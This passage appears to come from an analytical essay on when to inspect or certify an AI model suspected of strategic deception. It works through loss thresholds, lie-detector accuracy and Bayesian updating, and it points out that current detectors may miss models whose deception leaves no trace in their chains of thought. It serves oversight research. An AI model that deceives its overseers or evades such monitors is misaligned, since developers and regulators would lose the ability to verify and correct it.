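The losses are reversed when the decision is whether to certify the model as safe. Wrongly certifying it carries a loss of 100 and wrongly holding it back a loss of 1, so the probability that it is safe must exceed 100/101, or about 99 per cent. A 2 per cent chance of deception therefore justifies inspecting the model but is too high to certify it.

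The calculation assumes that inspection would catch the problem. If it catches only half of deceptive models, it prevents an expected loss of 50 instead of 100, and the threshold rises to about 2 per cent. If it catches only one in a hundred, the threshold is 50 per cent. Inspection could easily be this ineffective if the inspectors rely on the same doubtful detector that raised the alarm.

Cooney's best detector illustrates what current tools might tell us about one important reply. Suppose it correctly classifies 82 per cent of lies and 82 per cent of honest replies. An alarm then multiplies the odds of a lie by 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6, and the absence of an alarm divides them by the same amount. If we began with a 1 per cent probability of a lie, an alarm would raise it to about 4 per cent, well above the threshold for inspection. If we began with 10 per cent, no alarm would lower it to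 about 2.4 per cent, still too high to certify the reply. We could certify the reply after no alarm only if we had begun below about 4 per cent. Checking more replies would help less than it seems to, because the results would not be independent.

### When the probability has no basis

Even this calculation uses a success rate from models whose beliefs were readable in their chains of thought. Nobody has measured the rate for models that deceive without writing anything incriminating, because nobody has a reliably labeled set of them. The starting probability is also poorly founded, since we can't count how many earlier models were strategically deceptive. Auditing games give success rates only for planted objectives. Agreement among analysts, which Mahale proposed as a condition for filing claims with regulators, wouldn't provide the missing probability either, because the analysts might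 all have used the same mistaken label.

The formula will still produce an answer if the probability put into it is invented. If one expert puts the chance of deception at 0.1 per cent and another at 20 per cent, then under the formula the first should skip the inspection and the second should order it. Averaging their estimates gives about 10 per cent, which looks more precise but has no better basis than either estimate.

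It is more honest to use the whole range and check whether the decision changes within it. If everyone's estimate is between 2 and 20 per cent, inspection is justified and certification isn't, whichever estimate is right. If the range is 0.1 to 20 per cent, we can't use the formula to decide whether to inspect. Certification is still unjustified, because it requires good reason to think the chance of deception is below 1 per cent, and nobody has such a reason.

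We could instead choose the option whose worst mistake would do less harm, which doesn't require estimating a probability. Given the consequences here, we would always inspect and never certify. But we would then have to inspect for every danger anyone can imagine, including one suggested by a label picked at random. A developer with 10,000 suspicious directions can't inspect a model thoroughly for each of them.

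The developer can still decide what to inspect first. A direction that passes null controls and changes the model's behaviour when ablated deserves attention before one that only has alarming words at the top of its list of associated words. Ranking suspicions takes much less evidence than estimating how probable each one is, but a ranking isn't enough to certify a model.

A developer who can't establish that deception is improbable may be able to make it less harmful, for example by requiring a person to approve the model's actions. If this makes wrongly certifying the model 4 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, rather than 100 times, the required probability that it is safe falls from 99 to 80 per cent. Someone still has to justify that probability, but a rough estimate is more likely to be good enough.
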